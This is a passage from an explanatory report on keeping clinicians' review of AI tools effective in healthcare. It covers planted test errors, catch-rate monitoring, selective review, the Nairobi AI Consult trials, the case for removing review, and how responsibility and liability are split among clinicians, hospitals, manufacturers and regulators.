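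The airport's data also didn't show how often screeners raised false alarms. Systems that insert a picture of a whole bag can measure this by including some harmless bags. A hospital also needs test cases in which the tool's output is correct. Without them, it can measure how often clinicians catch errors but not how often they wrongly override the tool.

### Planted cases in a hospital

In a medical precedent that did not involve AI, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms into a screening service's normal work.

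A hospital could do something similar with discharge summaries by inserting a stopped drug into a few drafts. Suppose that 20 doctors each review 40 drafts a week and the software plants an error in 3% of them. That makes 24 planted errors a week, so the hospital would have its 62 errors in under three weeks, without an expert reading 3,100 cases. (Repeated cases from the same few doctors carry somewhat less information than 62 unrelated ones, so it would be wise to collect more.)

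Most of the effort goes into writing realistic errors. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the tool's own, the hospital will overestimate how many errors its doctors catch. The best source is the expert audit, which is too small to measure the catch rate but finds real mistakes to copy. The tool's mistakes may change when the supplier updates it, and the hospital will then have to update its library of planted errors. The planted drafts should otherwise look the same as real ones, including any confidence score.

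Planting errors may also make doctors more alert, because mistakes are no longer so rare. Airports use planted images partly for this reason. A hospital that measures its catch rate this way therefore can't assume that the rate will stay the same if it stops planting errors.

### Setting limits and responses

A measured catch rate is useful only if the hospital has decided what rate would be too low. The hospital first needs a baseline, which is the rate in the early months when doctors have the time and information set out in the specification. The baseline shows the normal rate on that ward, which may not be safe enough.

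The hospital should set the threshold according to the harm it is trying to prevent. Under the earlier safety claim, no more than 20 in 10,000 summaries go out with a stopped drug listed as current. If the software makes this mistake in 1% of drafts, or 100 in 10,000, doctors have to catch at least 80% of these errors. If an update raises the error rate to 2%, they have to catch at least 90%. A hospital that sets the threshold once and never measures the software's error rate again could meet the threshold and still exceed the limit of 20 in 10,000.

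Organisations sometimes set limits on much less evidence. The EU allows baggage screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a dissertation from Basel, notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over a session. The limit may be sensible, but only measurements can show whether 15 or 40 minutes would be better.

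Charting the catch rate over time helps separate real changes from chance. On a standard control chart, the limits lie three standard errors either side of the baseline. Suppose the baseline catch rate is 88%, the hospital's safety threshold is 80%, and doctors see 60 planted errors a month. The lower control limit is then about 75%, so the catch rate could fall to 78%, below the safety threshold, and still look like ordinary variation. With 150 planted errors a month, the lower limit rises to about 80%, the same as the safety threshold.

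With a very large sample, a statistically significant change can be too small to matter clinically. A hospital group with 10,000 planted cases could be confident that its catch rate had dropped from 88% to 86%, and reasonably do nothing. The MHRA found the same distinction between statistical and clinical significance throughout the Airlock, and recommends that manufacturers justify thresholds with both kinds of reasoning. It also suggests that manufacturers who rely on oversight as a risk control include signs of its quality in their monitoring.

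An overall catch rate can be high even when doctors miss many errors of one type. If they catch 95% of wrong doses and 55% of outdated results, and three-quarters of the planted errors are wrong doses, the overall rate is 85%. The hospital should break the figures down by site and type of error, and by patient group where the tool may work less well for some patients, as with skin tone for DeepX AI. But each breakdown needs its own sample. Five sites and four types of error make 20 combinations, and a margin of error of 10 percentage points in each would take about 1,240 planted errors. If each combination has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital should expect an average of one per round.

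The chart should also show when the software changed, because a drop in the catch rate just after an update suggests a different cause from a slow decline over a year. In the UK, rules on medical radiation already require providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with radiation, including the current version and its year of installation.

Delegates at the MHRA's workshop agreed that monitoring signals should be in place before deployment, not chosen after something has gone wrong. It is also sensible to plan the response in advance, with a named person and a deadline. In this invented plan for discharge summaries, signals that provide stronger evidence lead to stronger action.

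| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries approved in under 20 seconds | More than 2% in a week | The ward manager checks the rota and talks to the doctors within a week |
| Catch rate for planted stopped drugs | Below 80% in the latest 150 | From the same day, a pharmacist checks every drug list, and the lead consultant investigates |
| Catch rate for planted outdated results | Below 70% in the latest 150 | The safety officer reviews the screen layout and the time allowed within two weeks |
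| Correct drafts that doctors make wrong | More than 1% in the quarterly audit | The auditor discusses the cases at the next learning meeting |
| Serious error in a summary that reaches the GP | One case | The hospital contacts the GP and patient, and reports the incident |

Safe Summarisation has a comparable rule for the software. NHS England can't go ahead with a planned change until the new version meets set thresholds for the quality of its summaries. A hospital could add a check on the reviewer by having some doctors work through planted cases with the new version before the change.

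### Objections to planted cases

The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm a patient. A doctor might approve the draft with the stopped drug still in it, and the GP might prescribe it. To prevent this, the hospital could adapt the airport's method and have its software reveal and remove the planted error when the doctor clicks "approve", before it releases anything. She would then check the clean draft. This protects the patient only if nobody uses the draft before then. On a ward where nurses read unapproved summaries, the hospital shouldn't plant errors in them.

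This method is unsuitable for some tools. A fake sepsis alert would take a nurse away from patients who need her, and removing a real alert to see whether she notices would be indefensible. For these tools a simulation is safer, even though staff know they are being tested.

Doctors may also object to the deception. The airport screeners knew that some bags would contain planted images, though not which ones, and hospitals can be equally open with doctors. The practice also affects patients, because the hospital would be putting false information, even if only briefly, into a document about them. A hospital should explain the practice publicly and keep the planted text out of the permanent record. Using fictional patients would keep false information out of real patients' documents, but a doctor who knows everyone on her ward would recognise the fictional ones at once.

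Planted errors could also make doctors distrust a good tool. If the tool gets 1% of drafts wrong and the hospital plants errors in another 3%, a careful doctor sees four times as many errors as the tool makes. Immediate feedback helps because she learns which errors were planted. But Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted item, and they recommend keeping covert tests for this and other reasons.

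The extra workload is small by comparison. A doctor with 40 drafts a week would see about one planted error, and rechecking that draft might take her another eight minutes.

### Monitoring individual clinicians

All these methods produce data about named people, and doctors have good reason to worry about how managers will use it. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners whose results on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on these results. A hospital could easily use doctors' results in the same ways.

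One argument against it is statistical. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, and the rest is chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. Reliability rises with the number of test cases according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r*₁ is the present reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes:

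r₂ = kr₁/(1 + (k − 1)r₁)

At the airport, about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough. Doubling the number to 200 should raise it to about 0.82. In practice, the screeners needed an average of 214 images in a half-year to reach a reliability of 0.8. By the last half-year, they needed 324 because most of them scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart. In that half-year, 82% of the screeners saw fewer than 324 images.

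A doctor given one or two planted errors a week would see about 60 in a year. If the airport's average applied to her, it would take more than three years to judge her fairly, by which time both she and the tool would have changed. Doctors may differ from each other more than screeners do, in which case fewer cases would be enough. The data can still give a good estimate for the ward as a whole, even when there are too few cases to rank 20 doctors fairly.

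Delegates at the MHRA's workshop pointed out that it would also be a mistake to look for the cause mainly in individuals. If a doctor on the busiest shift has the lowest catch rate, the workload may be the reason.

Still, a hospital can't ignore a doctor who misses most planted errors. If her colleagues catch 80% and she catches 5 out of 20, the probability that a doctor with their catch rate would do so badly by chance is less than one in a million, and her patients are at risk now. A reasonable policy is to show each doctor her own results privately, give managers only ward-level figures, and agree in advance on a very low score that would prompt a conversation with the doctor and more test cases. Disciplining a doctor on the basis of 20 drafts would be unfair and would probably teach the others to focus on spotting the tests.

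## What can be done when review is not good enough?

If clinicians miss too many of an AI tool's errors, a hospital can help them check better, change what they check, or stop relying on their check. Telling them to be more careful won't help with the fact that errors are harder to catch when they are rare, appointments are short and the screen is hard to read. In the best-tested option, the clinician decides first and the software then checks her decision, which reverses the usual order. The evidence for several other options is indirect because it comes from studies designed to test something else.

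### Helping the reviewer

A clinician can form her own view before seeing the tool's output. The operators in the Copenhagen thyroid trial did this, and some still gave up correct biopsy recommendations after seeing the software's label. They might have done worse if they had seen the label from the start, but the trial had no group that did.

A first assessment also takes time. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* recommends that tools work alongside clinicians instead of adding a verification step. This is a consultancy's untested advice, and it has a drawback. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when its prompts were on the screen. A short first assessment, such as the five facts a doctor writes down before opening a draft discharge summary, may be a workable compromise, but it is also untested.

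The tool can also show how certain it is, so that clinicians can concentrate on weak outputs. This helps only if the tool is wrong more often when it is less certain. Stated certainty strongly influences clinicians, so a confident error could become even harder to catch. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook for regulatory specialists, suggests offering several possible answers instead. It cites a radiology study as evidence that accuracy might improve when the software identifies more than one choice. Links to source passages don't reveal omissions, and explanations helped only slightly in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

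Training could include practice on the tool's own mistakes. The trial in Pakistan showed that a general course on AI isn't enough to make doctors reject bad advice. Practice drafts can build on the general lesson that language models invent things by showing doctors what an invented follow-up appointment looks like in a tidy summary. Planted errors with immediate feedback would provide this practice during normal work. Doctors could learn to recognise only the planted errors, so the hospital should also test them on types of error they haven't practised.

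If doctors are rushed, the obvious remedy is to give them more time. The 1993 flight simulations suggest that freedom from other tasks matters too. A doctor may catch fewer errors in eight minutes next to a ringing phone than in five minutes in a quiet room. A hospital that already uses planted errors can test the effect of time with little extra work by giving some doctors eight minutes per summary and others twelve. If both groups catch about the same share of the planted errors, lack of time probably isn't the main problem.

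### Changing what the reviewer checks

A hospital can also send only the doubtful cases to a clinician. In an invented example, a tool gets 200 of 10,000 drafts wrong, and the software can pick out 2,000 uncertain drafts that contain 140 of those errors. Clinicians wrongly change 0.5% of the correct drafts they see.

| | Doctors review every draft | They review 2,000 and catch 80% | They review 2,000 and catch 90% |
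|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors in drafts nobody reviewed | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| AI errors that doctors missed | 40 | 28 | 14 |
| Errors that doctors introduced | 49 | 9 | 9 |
| **Errors left** | **89** | **97** | **83** |

Selective review does almost as well as full review here with a fifth of the work. If doctors use some of the time they save to read more carefully, it does better. However, more careful reading won't catch the 60 errors in drafts that go out unread, and those may be the dangerous ones.

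MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, is good evidence for matching the amount of review to the risk. The software scored each mammogram, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the increase in cancers found came from assigning radiologists this way.

Checking only a system's final diagnosis would save time but add risk. When Chen and colleagues replayed 96 cardiology admissions with several AI systems, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Many of these decisions omitted an urgent treatment or test. A doctor who saw only the final diagnosis would have had no reason to correct them, and by then it might have been too late.

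Adding a second reader can increase the number of errors. In the full-review column of the table, 89 drafts are still wrong after the first doctor has finished. Suppose a second doctor corrects half of these but also introduces errors into 0.5% of the correct drafts. She removes about 44 errors and adds about 50. The hospital would do better to have her flag disagreements for the two doctors to settle by checking the record than to let her overrule her colleague.

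Automated checks, such as TORTUS's mechanism for removing unsupported content, can stop some errors before a clinician sees them. A check that only highlights suspicious passages is less certain to help, because the doctor may skim the rest. Its value depends on how many errors it misses, which researchers in Nairobi measured for a tool that checks clinicians.

### The clinician decides and the AI checks

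Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool works in the background while the clinical officer records the patient's history, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and chooses treatment. Each time she leaves a field in the record, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the record and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice she can choose to open. Red brings up a warning that she must acknowledge, but she can keep her decision.

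Having the clinician decide first and the AI check afterwards has a safety advantage. A clinical officer who pays too little attention to AI Consult still gives the patient the treatment she would have chosen without it, whereas a doctor who pays too little attention to an AI draft lets the AI's error reach the patient. The advantage shrinks if the clinical officer thinks less carefully because she expects the software to warn her.

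*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

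OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated visit notes, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

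Access to the tool was not enough to get these results. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how she ranked on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. Penda had also made the software much faster during the first month, so the improvement can't all be attributed to coaching. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse towards the end.

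The timing of a check also matters. Penda considered running its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

The colours were informative but far from complete. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each last colour the software gave.

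| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

A red mark is a good reason to look again at a diagnosis or treatment, but the colour is uninformative about the choice of tests. A physician would still object to one in three treatment plans marked green, so a clinician who treats green as approval is making the mistake that the tool should prevent. Penda added the green mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would come.

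The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that people fear, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid red responses.

### A later trial of AI Consult

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the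 confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest and estimated that the tool might prevent at most 13 failures per 1,000 patients.

The notes did improve, in that expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents per patient to run. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool. The researchers found no sign that the tool caused harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

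The clinicians' responses to red alerts may help explain the small effect. A panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. The clinicians' main failure here was not following good advice, whereas experiments on automation bias concentrate on people accepting bad advice.

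Penda actively promoted the tool during the 2025 study, while the trial added no incentives to use it. Heavier promotion might therefore have produced a larger effect, but the two studies measured different outcomes, so comparing them can't show whether it did. iAfrica, a news site, reported that two patients died during the 2025 study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. Half the clinicians couldn't see the alerts, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone ignored one.

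More pressure to comply can also lead clinicians to follow bad alerts. The panel judged 4% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but the rate of unresolved alerts is calculated as if every alert were correct. A clinical officer can therefore improve their ranking by obeying all of them. A hospital that copies Penda's method should have experts check a sample of alerts and credit clinicians who rightly reject them.

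### Could a manufacturer plan to reduce review?

Pharmacies use DeepX's skin lesion tool with special imaging equipment, and a clinician confirms its outputs. In the MHRA's AI Airlock, the company explored whether it could reduce this confirmation in stages under a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, the manufacturer and the body that assesses the device agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make, within what limits and on what evidence. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new assessment each time.

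The MHRA didn't endorse the idea. It pointed out that cutting clinician confirmation might alter the device's risks, its class and the assumptions behind its original assessment, even if the model didn't change. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop in February 2026 thought that reduced oversight was more likely than not to be a significant change, though they weren't sure how to classify it. They agreed that a plan shouldn't cover any change that raised the risk class, and that such changes should go through formal reassessment. A draft UK regulation would allow these plans, but only for devices that an approved body oversees.

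Small changes are a particular problem because each one can look minor. A manufacturer might cut clinician confirmation from 100% of cases to 90%, then keep cutting until almost no cases are checked. Delegates wanted plans to track the combined effect of successive changes and to state when it requires reassessment. They also thought a plan shouldn't cover any change that can't be adequately monitored. Removing clinician confirmation takes away one way to discover errors just when the manufacturer needs more information, so the manufacturer would have to keep sending a random sample of cases to dermatologists.

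A poor choice of evidence for each step could also undermine the plan. Suppose it allowed less confirmation once clinicians had agreed with the tool in 99% of cases. Clinicians who had stopped checking the tool's output would reach that figure soonest, so automation bias would be taken as proof that review was unnecessary. Biopsy results and patient follow-up would be better evidence. The company would need separate results for patients with darker skin, for whom UK data are scarce.

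### Tools that already work without review

Skin Analytics sells DERM, software that assesses skin lesions for cancer. The company says DERM has a European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class, for use without clinician review. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that NICE, which assesses technologies for the NHS, has conditionally recommended DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence on whether it works and is worth the cost. According to *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, by the company's founder, Daly, the guidance recommends that a dermatologist also review patients with the two darkest of six skin types.

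The evidence for DERM, an AI skin cancer detector, is promising but limited. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* quotes NICE's view that DERM "may be able to" identify cancers about as accurately as teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses images remotely. EMJ's *The World’s First Autonomous AI Skin Cancer Detector Approved for Use* gives DERM's accuracy in ruling out cancer as 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. If these are the shares of cleared lesions that were not cancerous, DERM missed 2 cancers per 1,000 cleared lesions and the dermatologists missed 11. But such figures depend on how common cancer was among the patients, so the comparison is fair only if DERM and the dermatologists assessed similar patients.

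BriefGlance's *Smartphone AI Earns Top Medical Mark to Fight Skin Cancer* (2026), which relays a company announcement, reports that the technology has assessed more than 230,000 NHS patients and detected over 20,000 cancers. It also reports that a version for ordinary smartphones now has a Class III certificate for autonomous use. Readers can't tell from the number of cancers detected how many the software missed.

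The consultancy Hardian Health describes another example, a product from its client Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologist's list. People regularly audit a sample of its reports. Hardian Health argues that manufacturers use clinician review to push risk onto users and keep their products in a low regulatory class. It wants them to gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on an output. Hardian Health has a commercial interest in such claims, but it is right that making them would require stronger evidence.

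PCR tests detect genetic material in a sample. According to the RAPS textbook, the FDA requires the makers of one application that reads these tests to disable intervention by the molecular biologist, because the AI alone is more precise and reliable than the two together. Disabling intervention also reduces the risk that a laboratory will run fewer control samples than the manufacturer requires. However, the textbook is a secondary source, and it omits the product's name and the size of the difference. Without an FDA document to confirm it, the case illustrates the argument for removing review but is not evidence that a regulator has accepted that argument.

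### When should review go?

The argument for removing human review is strongest when clinicians introduce more errors than they correct, and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. Review then takes time and makes care worse. This is plausible for a PCR test, where the biologist reads the same curve as the software and has not met the patient.

This argument is less convincing when the remaining errors are rare but severe. Suppose that DERM clears 10,000 lesions, of which 20 are cancers, and that a dermatologist who reviews them finds half of those cancers but calls back 5% of the patients with harmless lesions (both rates are invented). She prevents 10 errors and causes 499, so she does harm if every error counts equally. But many patients would accept 50 unnecessary appointments to find one more melanoma. NICE's *The technologies* puts the extra cost of a virtual review by NHS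 staff at £8.20 per referral, or £8,200 for each additional cancer found in this example, before the cost of the appointments.

Ruling out rare errors takes many cases. If a tool makes no serious errors in 3,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error, with reliable follow-up for all of them. Even then, it has little evidence about patients or equipment that weren't in the study. A dermatologist who sees the patient may notice a second lesion that nobody photographed, but that is part of her own judgment about the patient, not a check of the software.

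If mistaken overrides are the problem, the hospital can take a step short of removal and let reviewers add referrals but not cancel them. A careless reviewer could then cause an unnecessary appointment but couldn't send a cancer patient home against the software's advice. This is a suggestion, and a hospital would have to test whether it could manage the extra appointments.

Before it removes review altogether, a hospital or manufacturer should be able to show that:

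- the tool alone does at least as well as the tool with review, with severe errors counted separately
- the comparison used review under decent conditions, because doctors who had only 40 seconds per case can't show that review is useless
- the evidence covers the patients and equipment in question, and a clinician still reviews cases outside it
- experts will continue to audit random cases, including those the tool clears
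- the service can bring review back quickly if the audit finds a problem

Delegates at the MHRA's workshop warned that returning to a service without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and workflows have changed. A clinic that no longer employs enough dermatologists to review every lesion can't restore full review by changing a software setting. It could have some dermatologists regularly review the audited cases to stay in practice, and agree in advance to slow or stop new referrals if full review has to resume.

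## Who is responsible for keeping the review effective?

Keeping review effective takes work from several parties, because the hospital controls how much time doctors have to read AI drafts and the manufacturer controls the software that produces them. The safety case therefore has to state who does which part. Liability, meaning who has to compensate a patient when review fails, is a separate question. In England the easiest person to sue is often the clinician, who has little power over the conditions in which she reviews.

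### What each party can find out and change

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advises the UK government, published its recommendations in September 2026. According to *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, one of the Commission's principles is that nobody should be responsible for something they can't understand, control or act on. In a safety case, this means each claim about review should be the responsibility of whoever can measure whether it holds and fix the problem if it doesn't.

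| Party | What it can find out | What it can change | Its part of the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Errors in its own tests, faults that customers report, what the next update alters | The model, the screen, the approval step, the instructions | The software's error rate, and a test before launch of how many errors typical users catch |
| Hospital | Who reviews, how long they have, how many planted errors they catch | Rotas, training, workload, whether the tool stays in use | The conditions for review, and the catch rate in routine use |
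| Clinician | What the patient wants, whether she had enough time and information today | Her decision about this patient | That decision, and reports of faults or impossible conditions |
| Regulator | Incidents and performance reports from many manufacturers | What evidence a manufacturer must submit, whether a device stays on sale | No claim of its own, but it decides what evidence is enough |

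The clinician can't be responsible for the claim that she catches 80% of errors, because she knows only about the errors she notices. The hospital can measure the catch rate on her ward and controls most of what could raise it. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the related point that regulation can set requirements, but the practices that develop on wards will influence how AI fits into care. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in the duties it will place on deployers.

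Unlike any single hospital, the manufacturer can compare hospitals. If 20 hospitals each plant 60 errors a month and share the results, the manufacturer has 1,200 cases, enough to estimate an overall catch rate near 80% to within about two percentage points. One hospital's 60 cases give a margin of about ten points. An update that made errors harder to see could show up in the pooled figures months before any hospital was sure of it.

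Regulators can have an even wider view, but only if people report problems. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* says that many clinicians don't know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which they report side effects and faulty devices to the MHRA, already covers AI-enabled devices. If an AI scribe falls outside device rules, the hospital itself has to ask for the evidence.

In its evidence to the Commission, the Health Innovation Network argued that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility, not shared responsibility. Its *Aligning vision and reality* calls for explicit accountability that doesn't overlap. This would help with the problem Gaube and colleagues found in hiring, where two overseers could each leave the job to the other. But some overlap in the work is useful. The manufacturer and the hospital should both watch the software's error rate, since either may notice a change first.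 It is enough that each claim has one named owner and everyone else has a duty to tell that owner what they find.

### The clinician as a "liability sink"

The law doesn't follow this division of work, and *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The paper starts from the usual design of clinical AI, in which the software makes a recommendation from electronic data. The clinician, who has also examined and talked to the patient, either accepts the recommendation or replaces it with her own decision.

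In an example from Lawton and colleagues, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes on the basis of coded data. The clinician may decide against it because of the patient's circumstances and wishes, but the recommendation may make her doubt her own sound judgment. She also knows little about the data the developers trained the software on, so she may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If she follows the recommendation and the patient comes to harm, she may be liable. Lawton and colleagues compare her to a heat sink, which takes up unwanted heat in a machine, because she absorbs liability for a recommendation she had no part in making.

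They see the same pattern in cars. In many Tesla collisions, they write, Autopilot handed back control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. A British court would probably still hold the driver liable.

English law makes the clinician a convenient defendant for several reasons.

- The patient has to show only that she was negligent and that this caused harm. A claim against someone further up the chain, such as the developer, needs more evidence about causation.
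- Her employer is vicariously liable, so it has to pay for her negligence at work, and a hospital can afford to.
- A product liability claim requires proof of a defect, which can take costly expert analysis if nobody can see how the software reached its answer.
- The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. It also judges defects at the time of supply, so it ignores later updates.

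A clinician found liable can ask the developer to contribute to the damages under a 1978 statute, but she has to prove that the developer was liable too. The developer may also have excluded such claims by contract.

A clinician can be a "liability sink" even though her employer usually pays, because the hospital's vicarious liability depends on a finding that she was at fault. Lawton and colleagues also describe "second victims", clinicians who develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after an incident. Many recover partly by learning from what happened, which is harder if nobody can explain the software's mistake.

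The paper's argument is based on how the law works, and it describes no case in which a court held a clinician liable for following a clinical AI tool. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declares as an interest that he is "a potential liability sink". The argument is more convincing for risk scores than for drafts such as discharge summaries. A doctor can't inspect the model behind either, and she has little to check a risk score against, but she can compare a summary's drug list with the chart if she has the chart and the time. For drafts, the unfairness comes mainly from the conditions of review, which the hospital can change.

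### Alternatives to accepting or rejecting a recommendation

Lawton and colleagues propose designs that give the clinician more to do than accept or reject a recommendation. In the first, the software predicts blood results and the risk of a heart attack for the patient with diabetes under each treatment, without recommending one. The doctor and patient then discuss the predictions and choose. In the second, a more advanced system also talks to the patient, asks about his worries over insulin, and explains itself to the doctor much as a colleague would in a team meeting.

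The paper doesn't claim that either design removes the clinician's liability, but it argues that she could accept it more comfortably because she would understand the decision and have real influence over it. Faulty information from the software would remain a matter for product liability law, which the UK would have to reform to cover software. The EU adopted such a reform later in 2024. The paper also cites a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into a shared insurance scheme for harm involving AI.

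The first design leaves more to professional judgment, but it doesn't necessarily make errors easier to catch. If the software underestimates the risk of a heart attack on one treatment, doctor and patient may discuss the options thoughtfully and still choose badly. A doctor can't check a predicted risk any more easily than a recommendation. Review is also harder to measure, because the doctor no longer plainly accepts or rejects an output. A hospital with such a tool would have to plant wrong predictions and see whether the final choices changed.

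### The case for one accountable professional

Many people in medicine would resist spreading responsibility more widely, with good reason. A patient needs someone who must answer for her care and can't refer her to the supplier. When several organisations share responsibility, each can blame the others while the patient waits for an explanation. In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Henrietta Hughes, a GP who was the Commission's deputy chair and is England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability if things go wrong.

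Individual accountability may also protect the clinician's freedom to decide. Whoever is liable for mistakes will want to control how people make decisions. If a supplier were liable whenever a doctor misused its tool's output, it would want rules about when doctors may depart from that output. A hospital that was responsible for every override might start asking doctors to justify each one. A doctor who has final responsibility is in a better position to refuse both demands.

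The present law also has an advantage for injured patients. By the York researchers' own account, suing over a clinician's negligence is cheaper and simpler than proving a defect in software. A reform that only moved liability from the doctor to the developer could therefore leave some patients without compensation.

Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* explains that the Australian government's guide to AI in clinical use makes clinicians responsible for confirming that records and results are accurate and complete before anyone acts on them. Australia's regulator of health professions also expects practitioners to understand a tool's training, intended use and limitations well enough to use it. Doctors can meet that duty only as far as the manufacturer tells them how the tool was trained.

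Most of these arguments are about the decision, not the conditions for reviewing an output. A doctor can be fully accountable for what she decides about a patient while the hospital is accountable for whether she had eight minutes and the drug chart to review the output. Making her liable for both wouldn't give her more time. The patient could still have a simple claim, because the hospital already owes him its own duty of care. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a systems-based model of negligence might be better for patient safety and for clinicians. If the hospital had to pay under such a model, it could try to recover part of the money from the supplier, which has more to do with why the output was wrong.

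### Following or rejecting AI advice in court

English courts usually judge a doctor by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. The first part is the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. The test predates clinical AI, so how it applies to these tools is partly guesswork.

If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from an AI tool, a court would probably ask whether other responsible doctors would have relied on the tool for that decision with the same amount of checking. If the tool recommended a drug and the patient's allergy to it was on the first page of the notes, the recommendation is unlikely to excuse her. She has a much better defence if the tool misread a scan that most radiologists would also have misread.

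A clinician who rejects a correct recommendation isn't negligent for that reason alone, because responsible doctors often disagree. Her position may weaken as the tool becomes part of ordinary practice, since fewer experts will then testify that they would have ignored its advice. The log also preserves the advice she rejected, and once the patient has come to harm, that advice will look more obviously right than it did at the time. A short note of her reasons, written when she made the decision, would help her more than anything she could reconstruct two years later.

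A doctor could therefore fear a claim whether she accepts the output or overrides it. The easiest response is to accept any plausible output, because agreement attracts less attention than an override. That would lower the catch rate. techUK quotes a warning in the Commission's earlier findings that liability must not create "excessive fear among clinicians or provider organisations".

If lawyers came to treat the AI as a member of the clinical team instead of a product, whoever employs it could be held liable for its conduct. Lawton and colleagues ask whether a court should judge it by the standard of a reasonable clinician or only that of a reasonable AI system. A developer that argued for the lower standard would be admitting that its tool gives worse advice than a doctor, and few hospitals would buy it.

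Mondaq's list of unsettled questions includes the standard of care, informed consent and insurance policies that don't mention AI. The Commission's call for evidence drew answers from 761 people and organisations. In each group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't represent clinicians or patients as a whole.

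Some clarification should come from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges. When Mondaq wrote about it, before the Commission's final report, its statement on liability for AI harms was due shortly. The Taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient can't sue the software and has to find a person or organisation that is liable. The Taskforce's statements explain existing law and don't bind courts. A hospital couldn't use even a very clear statement to work out how many minutes a careful review takes.

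### What the National Commission recommended

*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026) is the report of a commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025. It draws on surveys, public dialogues and working groups, and one of its three chapters is about responsibility across the whole system. The foreword, by a hospital doctor and a GP, describes the public's challenge as finding a way for AI and humans each to do what they are good at.

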